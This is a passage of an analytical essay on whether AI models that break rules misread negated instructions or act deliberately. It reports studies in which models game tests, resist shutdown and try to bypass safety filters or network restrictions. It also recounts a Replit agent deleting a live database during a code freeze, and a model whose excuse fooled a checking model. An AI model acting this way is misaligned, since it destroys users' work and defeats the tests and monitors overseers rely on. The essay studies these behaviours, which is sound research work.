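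That rise, from 24.0 to 31.6 percent, is the result here that best fits a ban backfiring, because naming the shortcut could have prompted the model to use it. Misreading the ban as a request would also increase cheating, but it should have done so on the coding problems too. The difference may be chance. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts, in which case even the drop from 37.5 to 20.0 percent could be luck. A test with an unrelated instruction of similar length would help show whether naming the forbidden act matters. The summary does not quote the instruction or give results for a second wording, so an excess fraction cannot be calculated from these rates either.

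Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested for similar behaviour in eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, a model must complete a set of written tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. The model can report the problem or invent an answer that passes an automatic check. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of their environment substantially reduced such behaviour but did not end it. Allowing them to give up on tasks they could not do had a similar effect.

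The tendency may come from reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for solutions that score well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after this training, and the later model in each pair exploited flaws more often, by between 32 and 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others. Using more reasoning on a task also raised the rate somewhat, but the effect varied between settings, and the differences in three of the six comparisons could be due to chance.

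By contrast, step-by-step reasoning greatly improved accuracy on negated questions. If cheating came mainly from misreading instructions, models with more training in reasoning should cheat less. The comparison is indirect because the cheating results come from runs without a ban. They show that training can make models more prone to cheat by default, so any later ban has a stronger tendency to counteract.

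Violations seem to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic monitored use of Claude Opus 5 inside the company and found attempts to bypass safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs (*System Card*, July 2026). It found that these attempts were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal.

This figure is not comparable with the rates on impossible tasks. In those tests the model cannot succeed honestly, while most ordinary work involves no such conflict. A network restriction is also a barrier in the software, and a model that tries to get past one may not have received any instruction about it. The finding about motive is more relevant, and it matches what Google DeepMind found in the shutdown experiment, where the model put finishing the task ahead of the restriction.

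### Whether to believe a stated reason

Much of the argument that models did not misread the rules they broke relies on what they wrote beforehand. A model that writes "I must comply with shutdown, but I also have to submit the answers" seems to have understood the rule. But this text may not describe the process that produced the model's action. It may be a plausible explanation for a choice made for other reasons, just as people sometimes explain their own behaviour incorrectly.

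In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the specification and justified it as a way to keep older programs working. A second model, which was checking for cheating, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had constructed an excuse or misunderstood the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues faced a similar difficulty. Models trained to reason mentioned more often than earlier models that they could score well without doing the task, but the earlier models may have considered this without writing it down.

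METR (2025) gave models clues and checked whether their written reasoning revealed that they had used them. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell that it had done so. By extension, the reasoning behind a plan with many steps should be more informative than the reasoning behind the choice of one word. However, METR's result concerns which information a model used and does not establish why a model gave one instruction more weight than another.

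The reasoning can also raise doubts about the experiment itself. Gemini's reasoning often suggested that the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle the model was supposed to solve. This idea appeared in 33 percent of the non-compliant runs with no instruction about shutdown, and in 89 percent of those where the user had told the model to comply. If the model took the warning as a challenge to overcome, it understood the wording of the instruction but misunderstood what the user wanted. It might behave differently in a real shutdown.

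The best way to check a model's stated reason is to treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the situation. In its reasoning, Gemini attributed its resistance to shutdown to the unfinished maths task, and it stopped resisting when the shutdown came after the task. In METR's programming task, o3 cheated less when cheating threatened its result. These experiments would support the same explanation even if nobody had read the models' reasoning. They do not prove that the written reasoning caused the behaviour, but they make it much less plausible that the models misread "not".

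### The Replit database

An incident from July 2025 shows how little one can conclude without such comparisons. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. He had told it repeatedly not to make changes without his permission. The agent later wrote that it had panicked and violated his instructions.

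That confession seems to restate the rule correctly, but it came after the deletion and in reply to someone asking about the rule, as did the OpenClaw agent's admission to Summer Yue. "Panicked" is a common human explanation for a hasty mistake, and it isn't reliable evidence of what happened inside the model.

Several explanations fit the public account. The agent may have misread the ban, or the ban may have dropped out of its input during the days-long project. The agent may have still had the ban in its input but given it too little weight while trying to fix a problem. It may also not have realised that its command would delete anything, in which case it broke the freeze without choosing to destroy the data.

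Nobody has published runs of the same session without the code freeze, or with a positive instruction such as "Ask me before every change". The agent's rate of destructive commands under each condition is therefore unknown, and a single deletion isn't enough to calculate an excess fraction. To classify the incident, Replit would need the exact input the model received before the command and any reasoning it wrote at that point. Replit could then restart the agent many times from the same state in a copy of the project, changing only the instruction.
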